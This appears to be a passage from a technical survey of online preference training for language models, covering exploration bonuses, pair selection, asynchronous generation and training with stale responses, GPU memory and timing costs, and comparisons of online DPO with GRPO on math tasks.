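The new term, with strength $\alpha$, lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy generated, whether or not they won. The DPO term doesn't change if both responses in a pair lose probability by the same factor, and the new term favors this shift. The freed probability goes to text that no one has compared. This can also happen in offline DPO, but here the policy samples from that text in the next round and the judge evaluates the new responses.

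Xie and colleagues interpret the term as optimism. In the DPO derivation, a response's reward equals $\beta$ times its log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which measures how much reward is available on prompt $x$. If the reward of $\tilde y$ stays the same and its log-ratio falls, $\beta\log Z(x)$ must rise. The policy therefore behaves as though better responses exist elsewhere, until new verdicts show otherwise.

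For $T$ comparisons, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the best policy found, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}.$$

$J_\beta$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, $V_{\max}/\beta$ limits the size of the log-ratios, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The important constant, $C_{\text{cov}}$, depends on how well the best conceivable data distribution would cover good responses. It can be far smaller than the coverage constants for offline DPO, which depend on how well the reference policy covers those responses. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many comparisons, and the number needed does not grow exponentially with $1/\beta$.

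The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a model class that contains the optimal policy, and an exact minimum of the loss in every round. The last condition is hard to meet because the bonus makes the problem non-convex even for simple policies. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is also large, about 22,000 for rewards up to 5. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants without a principled bonus while using significantly less preference data.

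XPO's bonus treats all departures from the reference policy's responses alike, including text that the policy has already explored thoroughly. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, keep track of what the data already contain. Their method, COPO, maximizes

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right],$$

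where $N(x,y)$ counts how often the response has occurred and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A response seen once earns a bonus of about 1, and one seen 100 times earns about 0.1. If rewards are linear in known features, an idealized version of the method has a total shortfall that grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

Exact counts are useless for text because almost no long response occurs twice. Bai and colleagues estimate them with a small network that takes the language model's internal representation of a response as input. Each time a response occurs, they train the network to predict a new list of random labels, each +1 or −1. The best prediction for a response seen $m$ times is the average of its labels, and the expected square of that average is $1/m$. A response that resembles many earlier ones therefore gets a small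 bonus even if its wording is new.

They trained for three rounds on separate portions of UltraFeedback's prompts. In each round, the policy wrote one new response per prompt, a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters ranked it with the dataset's two responses, and the best and worst of the three became the pair. The baselines were DPO in the same rounds and SELM, an earlier method with a bonus based on the policy's own probabilities. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

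| | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 3 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.5 | 22.2 | 30.9 | 33.2 |
| SELM | 20.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 | 34.7 |
| COPO | 26.4 | 26.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 |

COPO has the highest score in every column, but the timing of its gains is odd for an exploration method. In the first round, the starting policy wrote the new responses before any bonus could influence it, so COPO's 5.9-point lead on Zephyr after that round can't come from finding better responses. Between the first and third rounds, when exploration should help, COPO gained less than DPO on both models. SELM gained more than DPO on both, as one would expect from exploration.

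A response can also be novel because it is longer. In COPO's last round on Zephyr, responses grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters. The raw win rate rose by a point, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 27.2 to 26.9. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus contributed to the added length and suggest combining it with a length control.

### Active selection against random pairs

Active selection tries to predict which pairs will be most informative before sending them to the judge, so that the policy can learn more from each verdict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO with four policies of up to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples each. The judges were DeBERTa, a small and old reward model; two newer reward models, Beaver and Skywork; and three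 sizes of GPT-5.

The active strategy first keeps the prompts on which the policy is least certain, as measured by the entropy of its responses. Among those prompts, it selects the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. The baseline picks pairs at random. Both used the same labelling budget and 625 training steps, with three random seeds per setting.

Random selection had a higher average win rate against the starting policy than active selection in 17 of the study's 27 combinations of task, judge and policy. With a GPT-5 model as judge, random selection did better in all six comparisons. On UltraFeedback with the full GPT-5, random selection reached a win rate of 54.7% and active selection 49.0%, no improvement on the starting policy. Each cycle of sampling and updating took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

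Active selection sometimes looked safer. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness with Beaver as judge, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and stayed level with actively selected ones. The standard deviation of 15.9 points across three seeds suggests that a single run collapsed. But on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa as judge, Llama 3.2 3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

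Oh and colleagues conclude that random pairs work well because a modern policy's own samples are informative enough. Their choice of active strategy may matter just as much, because it uses the policy's implicit reward to measure the gap between two responses. Tang and colleagues found that policies rank pairs of their own responses hardly better than chance, so a wide implicit gap is weak evidence that two responses differ in quality. In Melikidze and colleagues' comparison, the two rules that predict the gap in advance used separately trained reward models instead. Oh and colleagues tested only one active strategy and did not try pairing the best response with the worst by the judge's scores, so their result isn't evidence against that simpler rule. Neither they nor Melikidze and colleagues measured how much the simpler rule improves on random pairs when all the responses are fresh samples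 from the policy.

### Using the score itself

Reducing the scores for $K$ responses to one chosen and one rejected response discards most of the information. The label doesn't record the size of the score gap, whether both responses were good or both were bad, or how the rest of the group scored.

Direct Advantage Regression, the method of He and colleagues, keeps all $K$ responses. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and rescales the result to give an advantage $A(x,y)$. The policy then trains on every response by ordinary fine-tuning, with the weight

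$$w(x,y)=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta+\eta}\right).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy that generated the responses, $\beta$ weights the KL penalty that keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, and $\eta$ weights a second KL penalty that keeps it close to $\pi_t$. The formula comes from the same kind of closed-form solution as DPO, with the second penalty added. High-scoring responses get more weight, and responses that $\pi_t$ already produces more often than the reference policy does get less. No response gets a negative weight, so unlike DPO, the method never directly lowers a response's probability.

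He and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B with Qwen2 72B as judge, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the starting policy.

| Method | Feedback | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | pairwise verdicts | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| RLOO, a policy-gradient method | scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the best-scoring response | scores | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
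| Direct Advantage Regression | scores | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

The methods that used scores needed one-fifth to one-third as many judgments as those that used pairwise verdicts. Part of this saving may come from the scores being more accurate rather than more detailed. When Llama 3.1 405B scored each response separately for harmlessness, its judgments matched people's on 81.6% of pairs, against 60.3% when it compared the two responses directly. For GPT-4 judging helpfulness, the two figures were almost equal.

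The final win rates don't show that the size of the score differences matters much. RLOO also uses that size, and it finished close to online DPO on all three tasks. On summaries, fine-tuning on the best response alone did as well as the full method, although it produced much longer summaries.

In tests on the helpfulness task, the method worked best with $\beta+\eta$ set to 0.05 and the weights capped at 20. With those values, and ignoring the factor for the reference policy, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, and one 0.15 standard deviations below average gets a weight of 0.05. Most responses therefore count either fully or hardly at all, so the trainer is again using little more than a binary label, now applied to each response instead of each pair.

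## Running generation, judging and training together, from late 2024

Offline DPO reads finished pairs from disk, but an online trainer has to generate and judge responses before each update. Sampling four or eight responses per prompt instead of two adds to this work. The extra models take up memory, and the hardware for one job may sit idle while another runs. From late 2024, researchers began to overlap generation, judging and training. This saves time, but the policy then trains on responses from a slightly older version of itself.

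### Memory and time for an 8-billion-parameter policy

Training with 16-bit numbers and Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weights take 2 bytes and their gradients another 2. Adam also needs a 32-bit copy of the weights and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each. A model that isn't being trained needs only the 2 bytes for its weights. The table assumes a reward model of the same size as the policy.

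| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights and gradients | 4 | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Optimizer state | 12 | 96 GB | 96 GB |
| Reference policy | 2 | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Generating copy of the policy | 2 | none | 16 GB |
| Judge | 2 | none | 16 GB |
| Total | | 144 GB | 176 GB |

Offline DPO can do without the reference policy during training because its responses never change, so the trainer can compute their reference log-probabilities once and store them. In online DPO every response is new, so the reference policy has to stay available. A judge with 70 billion parameters would add another 140 GB to the total, more than the policy and its optimizer state together.

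Generation also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the transformer doesn't recompute them for every new token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token. A 512-token prompt with a 1,024-token response takes 0.2 GB, and 256 such sequences at once take about 50 GB. The total for online DPO is then close to 230 GB, or three 80 GB GPUs, before counting the intermediate results that training has to store.

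Generation is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time. For each token, the GPU reads all 16 GB of weights from its memory. An A100, a common data-center GPU, reads about 2 TB per second, so each token takes at least 8 milliseconds and a 1,024-token response at least 8 seconds. Training on the finished response involves three times as much arithmetic but takes about 0.3 seconds at half the chip's peak speed, because the tokens are already known and the GPU can process them in parallel.

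Generating many responses together narrows this gap, since each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. In principle, generating 256 responses takes only a few times as long as generating one, while training on 256 takes 256 times as long as training on one. Whether generation takes most of the time therefore depends on the software and response length. Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration* describes ordinary generation inside the training library as a major bottleneck for online DPO and GRPO, particularly with large models and long reasoning. A 30,000-token chain of reasoning takes at least four minutes on the A100 above, and batching doesn't shorten that time.

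In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the generation speed of Hugging Face's transformers library, built mainly for training, with that of vLLM, an open-source engine built only for generation. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 128-token responses, vLLM was 12 times as fast. For a batch of 1,024 answers to math problems, transformers took about 60 seconds on four A100 GPUs, and vLLM took 11.5 seconds on one.

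Skipping generation altogether takes even less compute. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained code models on stored programs with recorded test results, using a policy-gradient loss and a single 80 GB GPU. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took just under three hours and raised its score on simple Python problems by 15%. However, training for too long on the fixed data could ruin a model. At one learning rate, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked after four passes through the data and solved no problems by the seventh.

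### The parts of a working system

Most systems run the policy in two programs, a trainer and an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang. According to *LlamaRL* (2025), this is because training and generation have different constraints and benefit from different optimizations. For example, vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks that can be stored anywhere in memory, which leaves fewer unusable gaps and makes room for more responses at once.

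Responses also differ in length. In one of Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, the average was about 290 tokens and the limit 1,024. If a batch kept every slot until a maximum-length response finished, 72% of the slot time would be wasted. Modern engines avoid this by giving each free slot to the next prompt immediately. Once the prompts run out, however, a few long responses hold up everything else. SGLang's guide suggests stopping generation once there are enough responses and finishing the incomplete ones in the next step. Discarding them would be simpler but would bias the training data toward short responses. In online DPO, a slow response also holds up its partner, because the judge can't rank a pair until both responses are finished.

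After each update, the engine still has the old weights. Sending 16 GB of new weights over a 400-gigabit link takes about a third of a second, but sending the 2 TB of a trillion-parameter model would take 40 seconds. Developers used to write their own code for this transfer. *Native RL APIs in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard interface with four phases. The trainer and the engine connect once at the start. For every update, the engine prepares to receive weights, the trainer sends them in one or more pieces, and the engine does any final processing, such as converting them to a lower precision. Between separate GPUs, the weights travel over the network or a direct link. On a shared GPU, the trainer only passes the engine their memory location. SGLang can also load new weights from disk, which is slower but lets extra engines join during a run.

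Large models need many GPUs, and the trainer and the engine usually divide the weights among them differently. A simple solution is for the trainer to gather the full weights and broadcast them to every engine GPU, which keeps only its own part. *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), by LMSYS, the research organization behind SGLang, describes an alternative in which the trainer's machines first arrange the weights in the engine's layout in CPU memory, then send each GPU only what it needs. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) present another system for models of this size in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*. Each worker in that system fetches only its own slice, according to vLLM's *Weight Transfer*.

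The judge is easier to run than the policy because its weights never change. SGLang's guide recommends running the reward model and the generating policy as independent servers, with a router that sends requests elsewhere if a server fails. A reward model adds little time, but a prompted judge that writes out its reasoning also has to generate text, which may take longer than generating the policy's responses. A rule-based check runs on CPUs.

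The trainer and the inference engine can share GPUs or use separate ones. On shared GPUs, SGLang can release the memory for its weights and KV cache during training and reclaim it afterwards without restarting. Every GPU then works on the current job, but switching takes time and the software is hard to maintain. Noukhovitch and colleagues cite NeMo-Aligner, an Nvidia training library that shared GPUs with Nvidia's own inference engine. Its developers spent six weeks adopting a new version of the engine, and the next version came out the week they finished. With separate GPUs, neither program has to change, but one set of GPUs sits idle while the other works.

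### Overlapping the jobs

Suppose four GPUs generate and judge responses and four others train the model. For one batch, generation takes 60 seconds, judging 15 and training 25 (invented figures). If the jobs run in sequence, a step takes 100 seconds and the training GPUs are idle for 75 of them.

In asynchronous training, the trainer works on the previous batch while the other GPUs generate and judge the next one. Each step takes 75 seconds, the time it takes to generate and judge a batch. The training GPUs are still idle for 50 of those seconds, so it would make sense to move two of them to generation. If each job's speed is proportional to its number of GPUs, both sides would then take 50 seconds.

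If all eight GPUs worked on one job at a time, the three jobs would also take 50 seconds: 30 for generation, 7.5 for judging and 12.5 for training. Overlapping only saves the time that GPUs assigned to separate jobs would otherwise spend waiting. Whether it is faster than sharing all eight GPUs depends on how long switching between jobs takes and how well each job spreads over more GPUs. Long responses favor overlapping, because extra GPUs do little to speed up the last few responses in a batch.

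While the trainer computes an update, the engine writes the next batch with the weights from before that update, so every pair is stale by one update when the trainer gets to it. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a way to overlap generation and training without this staleness. The engine puts each finished response in a queue, and the trainer starts on it while the engine writes the rest of the batch. The engine gets new weights only between batches, so one policy writes the whole batch, but some waiting remains at the start and end of each batch.

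Other systems allow more staleness, within a limit. *DORA* (2026) states the usual rule,

$$v(\theta)-v(w_i)\le K,$$

where $v$ counts policy versions, $\theta$ is the policy in training and $w_i$ is the version that wrote response $i$. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes training with GRPO under a limit of $K=1$. The trainer discards older responses, and if the next batch isn't ready, it waits.

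New weights can also arrive while the engine is generating a response. vLLM can pause such responses, load the weights and continue, so two or more versions of the policy generate parts of the same text. In the Motif 3 runs, the engine also kept the cached keys and values that the older weights had produced. SGLang can record which version generated which tokens. A policy-gradient trainer may need that record, but the DPO loss doesn't use it.

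### How online DPO, PPO and RLOO cope with stale responses

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how much staleness different methods can tolerate. Their main task was summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia models. As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, a large "gold" reward model, here with 6.7 billion parameters, stood in for human raters. It relabelled the human preference pairs, and a smaller reward model trained on those labels served as the judge.

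Each run controlled staleness by generating enough responses for $N$ updates, then making all $N$ updates before generating more. The first update was on-policy, and the last used responses that were $N-1$ updates old. All runs had 256 updates of 512 responses each, so the policy generated new responses 256 times at $N=1$ and only four times at $N=64$, which is close to iterative DPO.

PPO's win rate against human-written summaries fell as $N$ grew, with little difference between $N=1$ and $N=2$. Stale responses slowed PPO down, but the win rate at any given KL divergence from the SFT model was about the same for every $N$.

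The group then compared PPO with online DPO and RLOO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt and needs no value model. PPO did best with fresh responses, but PPO and RLOO both lost much of their performance as $N$ increased. The group had already added a correction for stale data to RLOO, without which its performance dropped to zero at $N=16$. At $N=4$, online DPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than either method, and at $N=64$ only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount.

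Online DPO used two responses per prompt and the other methods used one, which might have explained its advantage. The group therefore also tried fine-tuning on the better of two responses. This method also performed poorly with stale data, so they suggest that the advantage comes from contrasting a better response with a worse one.

Larger policies were more robust to staleness. With 410 million parameters, online DPO's results at $N=16$ and $N=32$ were far from its best, while with 2.8 billion even the worst result, at $N=64$, was close to the best. Training with a larger reward model reached the same win rate at a lower KL divergence, a sign of less over-optimization, but was no more robust to staleness. The finding that robustness grows with policy size rests on only three models, all small by current standards.

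### Measured savings

An actual asynchronous run always trains on responses that are one update old, which is mild compared with $N=64$. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried it on three tasks. For summaries, they used four A100s, one for generation with vLLM and three for training. Asynchronous online DPO matched the synchronous version in win rate and KL divergence at all three model sizes, and it was 25% faster at 2.8 billion parameters. But the synchronous version generated responses on all four GPUs with the slower transformers library, so part of the speedup came from vLLM.

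The other two comparisons are cleaner, since both versions generated with vLLM on one GPU and trained on the rest. One trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot on eight H100s, and GPT-4o compared its responses to human-written ones. The other trained Rho 1B, a small model with extra math training, on GSM8K with a rule-based check of the final answer. The policy wrote four answers to each math problem, and the best and worst became the pair.

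| | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, before online training | 31.8% win rate | |
| Chatbot, online DPO, synchronous | 57.2% | 230 |
| Chatbot, online DPO, asynchronous | 57.2% | 142 |
| Chatbot, PPO, synchronous | 53.0% | 507 |
| Chatbot, PPO, asynchronous | 52.6% | 446 |
| Math, before online training | 40.3% accuracy | |
| Math, RLOO, synchronous | 50.0% | 385 |
| Math, online DPO, synchronous | 52.2% | 218 |
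| Math, online DPO, asynchronous | 52.6% | 129 |

The paper calls the asynchronous chatbot run 38% faster and the math run 68% faster, but the first figure is the share of time saved and the second is the increase in speed. The math run took 41% less time, so the two savings are nearly the same. The chatbot figure may also be too high. The paper's appendix gives 213 minutes for the synchronous chatbot run and 154 for the asynchronous one, a saving of 28%, and its timings of individual steps agree with that. Generation took 21 seconds per step and training took 33, so perfect overlap would have cut each step from 54 seconds to 33. Steps actually took 39 seconds because the two jobs slowed each other down. Both ran in one Python program, which executes only one thread at a time, and sending new weights to the generation engine held up the GPUs.

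PPO also lost almost nothing at a staleness of one update, so DPO's tolerance is an advantage mainly when staleness is larger. Online DPO's higher win rate as a chatbot may partly reflect the length of its responses, which averaged about 290 tokens compared with about 225 for PPO. The evaluator was a language model, and such evaluators tend to favor longer responses.

If generation and training don't take equally long, the faster one can do extra work. On summaries, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generating on one, so Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy write four responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. This roughly doubled the score gap within a pair. With half as many updates, the policy reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as in synchronous training. If the trainer is instead waiting for responses, it can update two or three times on each batch.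 That raised the win rate for a given number of responses at the two smaller model sizes. Both methods moved the policy further from the SFT model for the same win rate. The group concedes that well-optimized synchronous libraries would probably outperform its setup.

### Why the DPO loss tolerates older responses

A policy-gradient method estimates how the average reward of the current policy would change, so it needs responses from that policy. If an older version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote them, the trainer can correct for this by weighting each response with the ratio

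$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

These ratios can become extreme for long responses. If the new policy gives every token of a 500-token response a 1% higher probability, the response gets a weight of $1.01^{500}\approx145$. PPO limits the ratios, usually token by token, which keeps a few responses from dominating the update but makes the correction inexact.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that when responses are very stale, a few of them dominate the updates in REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and in GRPO. They track this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four.

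The DPO loss has no such ratio and applies to any two texts, whoever wrote them. Its gradient weight also makes repeated updates in the same direction progressively smaller. Fine-tuning on the better response has no ratio either, but it lacks this weight and raises the probability of the chosen response without comparing it to anything. That may be why stale data hurt fine-tuning much more than it hurt online DPO.

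As judged pairs age, online DPO gradually becomes offline DPO. An old pair can still be a valid comparison but no longer be useful, because the policy may have stopped making the mistakes that were judged. The 410-million-parameter results show that this can happen within 16 updates.

Other losses may tolerate even staler responses. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses a loss designed for responses from other policies and reports training about five times as fast as Noukhovitch and colleagues' asynchronous DPO runs on the summarization task, with equal compute. Policy-gradient methods have also improved. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and report stable training on responses up to 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition math and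 code. It is therefore unclear from the 2024 ranking of online DPO, PPO and RLOO which method copes best with staleness today.

### When the engine and the trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, the engine and the trainer assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. They use different low-level code, and rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which can change with the number of requests the engine handles at once. These small differences add up across tokens. If the engine's log-probabilities are higher than the trainer's by 0.002 per token on average, its log-probability for a 1,000-token response is too high by 2, which makes the probability too high by a factor of 7.4.

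A policy-gradient trainer that takes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from the engine carries this error into its importance weights. The training system ROLL Flash, described in *Part II* (2025), therefore caps the ratio between the trainer's and the engine's probabilities, for example at 5. Another solution is to remove the differences. vLLM's example script *RLHF Async New APIs* uses a mode in which the output doesn't depend on how many requests share a batch, and SGLang has a similar mode. According to SGLang's guide, the probabilities match fully only if the trainer uses the same low-level code.

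Online DPO mostly avoids the problem because its trainer takes only the text from the engine and itself computes the log-probabilities under both the policy and the reference policy. The mismatch then has only the effect of a slightly different policy having written the responses, much as if they were a little stale. But if the inference engine computed the reference log-probabilities to save memory, the same error of 2 would enter the log-ratio and, with $\beta=0.1$, shift the implicit reward by 0.2 before the policy had learned anything.

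### Software for online DPO in 2026

vLLM and SGLang only generate text and receive weights, so they work with any loss. The choice of trainer is narrower. Hugging Face's TRL, where online DPO has experimental status, can use vLLM in two ways. By default the engine runs inside the training program and shares its GPUs. Alternatively it runs as a server on GPUs of its own, and Hugging Face's *Speeding Up Training* gives an example with four GPUs for each side. The trainer sends new weights to the server after computing an update. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 1.7 still lists example scripts for online DPO with text models and with models that also read images.

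Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes newer asynchronous trainers for GRPO and for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, but not for online DPO. Both trainers discard responses that lag too many weight updates behind, and a setting controls the limit. Noukhovitch and colleagues published their own code for asynchronous online DPO. They ran the chatbot experiments in Open Instruct, a training library from the Allen Institute for AI that has since adopted their one-step overlap.

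## Rule-based rewards, GRPO and training collapse, 2025

By 2025, GRPO had become a popular way to train models on math and other problems where a program can check each answer. Online DPO can use the same checks. When researchers at Meta trained the same model with each method, the results were similar, and both did much better than offline DPO. The experiments also showed several ways an online run can collapse.

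### Pairs from right and wrong answers

A rule-based check gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The trainer samples several answers to a problem, then randomly picks a correct one as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution, so either can become the chosen response.

If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, there is no pair and the trainer skips the problem for that step. With $K$ independent answers, each correct with probability $p$, this happens with probability

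$$p^K+(1-p)^K.$$

The chance that eight answers are all correct or all wrong is under 1% when $p=0.5$ but 66% when $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05. Real datasets contain many problems that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated from the known solve rates of 215,608 problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Skipping these groups wastes the time spent generating them, but they contain no contrast to learn from. A problem that the policy always fails now may still produce a pair later in training.

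A rule-based check can need a lot of preparation. For the Meta study *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues took problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. They removed proofs, which a program can't easily check, and multiple-choice questions, which a policy can answer without useful reasoning. They also removed synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong. This left 261,440 problems. The checking program, Math-Verify, accepts equivalent forms of an answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5.

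### What GRPO takes from a group

GRPO samples a group of $K$ responses to a prompt and compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the group's average. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{j}\min\big(\rho_{i,j}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,j},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big],\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)},$$

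usually with a separate KL penalty added. The advantage $A_i$ is positive for responses that did better than average and negative for the others. $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,j}$ is the probability of its $j$-th token under the current policy divided by the probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1. When the trainer makes only one update per batch, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect.

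If $c$ of the $K$ answers are correct, the advantages take only two values. Leaving aside the KL penalty and the division by length, Bay and Yearick show that the on-policy update for one prompt is then exactly

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}A_i\,g(y_i)=\frac{\sqrt{c(K-c)}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_+-\bar g_-\big).$$

Here $\bar g_+$ is the average of the log-probability gradient $g(y)$ over the correct answers, and $\bar g_-$ is its average over the incorrect ones. If the group of answers to a problem is all correct or all incorrect, GRPO makes no update, and online DPO skips the problem too.

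Online DPO moves the policy in the same direction as GRPO on average. While the policy still matches the reference policy, every pair has weight one half, and averaging over the random choice of pair gives $\frac{\beta}{2}(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$. The methods differ in how strongly they weight each problem. If one answer in eight is correct, GRPO's coefficient is 66% as large as for an even split. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, reduces this to 44%. Online DPO weights both problems equally, so it gives relatively more weight than either method to problems that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails.

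*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the GRPO and DPO gradients combine the same differences between correct and incorrect responses, but with different positive weights. The weights can still matter a lot. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy's preference for the correct response grows relative to the reference policy's, while GRPO's depends only on the proportion of correct responses in the group.

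With a reward model as the judge, online DPO and GRPO use different information. For four responses scored 7.4, 6.9, 6.8 and 5.2, online DPO would typically pair the first with the last and ignore the other two. GRPO subtracts the average of 6.575 from each score, so it raises the probability of the first three responses and lowers that of the last. GRPO keeps the size of the score differences, but it has to process all four responses in the training step, whereas online DPO needs memory for only two.

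### GRPO with two responses

If GRPO works mainly by contrasting good and bad responses, it might not need a large group. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the smallest possible group, two responses. If only one is correct, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. If both are correct or both are incorrect, both advantages are zero.

Two responses give a poor estimate of the policy's success rate $p$ on a problem, so the advantages are noisy, but they are correct on average. A correct response gets +1 only if its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, so its average advantage is $1-p$. An incorrect response gets −1 only if its partner is correct, so its average advantage is $-p$. Subtracting $p$ from each reward would give the same values. Standard GRPO with a very large group differs only in that it also divides by the standard deviation of the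 rewards. The trainer can reduce the noise by including more problems in each batch.

Wu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on math problems and tested them on five benchmarks. They report that training with two responses per problem achieved 98.1% of the performance of training with sixteen, using one-eighth as many responses and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes the accuracy the models had before training. Averaged over all runs and benchmarks, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 38.3% with two responses and to 39.4% with sixteen, so two responses produced about 94% of the improvement that sixteen did.

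Small groups may still do worse on difficult problems. When Wu and colleagues allowed one of the smaller models 32 attempts per problem on AIME 2025, a competition exam, it solved 56.4% of the problems after training with sixteen responses per problem and 46.8% after training with two. They argue that small groups don't reduce exploration, because eight separate pairs of attempts are at least as likely to include a correct answer as sixteen attempts at once. However, their main experiments didn't give the smaller groups those extra attempts. On a problem the policy solves 5% of the time, sixteen attempts include a correct one 56% of the time, and two attempts only 10% of the time.

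The paper's subtitle describes GRPO as "secretly DPO". Two-response GRPO resembles online DPO, but it lacks the DPO loss's weight that depends on the reference policy. Without that weight, it keeps pushing apart responses that the policy already separates widely, until it reaches the clipping limit. The DPO loss would push such responses apart less. The paper's analysis is also limited to right-or-wrong rewards.

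### Offline, semi-online and online training on one model

Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the response-generating model every $s$ updates. Setting $s=1$ gives online DPO. At $s=\infty$ the starting model generates all the responses, which is offline DPO. They call the intermediate settings semi-online. These resemble the staleness experiments of Noukhovitch and colleagues, but with a larger policy and longer training.

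All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One task was solving math problems from NuminaMath, with Math-Verify as the judge. The other was answering ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, with the reward model Athene-RM-8B as the judge. For each chat request, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair. The group used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, or 16 for generation when they combined the tasks.

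The researchers ran GRPO only at $s=1$ because they found no proof that its correction for stale responses works when one advantage applies to a whole response. The study therefore doesn't show whether GRPO would also do well with less frequent refreshes.

The table gives accuracy on math problems, averaged over 50 answers to each.

| | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
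| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, eight responses | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO improved only about half as much as the other methods. The differences among the last four rows are too small to rank them. The standard errors on MATH-500 are 1.1 to 1.3 points, and they measure only variation between sampled answers, not between training runs. Increasing the GRPO group size beyond eight responses didn't help. Groups of four scored 55.7% on MATH-500, and groups of twelve scored 57.6%.

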